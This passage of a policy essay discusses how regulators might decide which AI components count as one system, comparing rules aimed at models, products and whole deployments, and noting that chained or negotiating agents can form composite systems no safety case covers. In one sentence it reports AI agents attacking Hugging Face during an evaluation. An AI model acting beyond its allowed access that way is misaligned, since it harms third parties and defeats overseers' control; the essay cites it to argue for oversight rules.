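Regulators could use a similar rule to decide which components count as one system when they assess the three properties. The four systems at the chemical company would count as one if they were connected automatically, and as separate systems if a manager revised the planner's instructions before the agent received them. They would still count as one if the manager approved the instructions without reading them. It is harder to classify the systems if the manager considered the instructions carefully and changed nothing, so regulators might prefer to ask whether a person had made a real decision.

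Regulators could apply the count to models, to products or to whole deployments, meaning everything that an operator has connected for some purpose.

| What the rule classifies | Advantage | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Regulators can inspect a few developers before release | Tools, permissions and other systems that customers add |
| Products | It covers a model and the scaffold sold with it | Combinations of products from different sellers |
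| Deployments | It covers the actual connections, permissions and human decisions | What the same model could do elsewhere, and harm during development |

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* suggests that AI companies may increasingly sell models and scaffolds together as finished agents, which may make product rules more useful. But a product rule would still treat the chemical company's four purchases separately.

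I think the rule should count the three properties across the whole deployment, because that is what people have to control. But we can't expect a chemical company to measure a superhuman planner's abilities, so developers should test how much their models and products could add to a combined system, and state which connections their safety cases cover. A rule limited to customers' deployments would not have covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face during an evaluation, so models also need separate rules during development.

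A deployment can also grow without anyone planning it. If the fertiliser company's agent starts negotiating automatically with a supplier's agent, each agent can influence what the other does, and the two companies are in effect running one composite system. Each company's safety case might describe only its own half, so the rule should require a new assessment whenever an operator lets its system take instructions from or give instructions to a system that the safety case doesn't cover.
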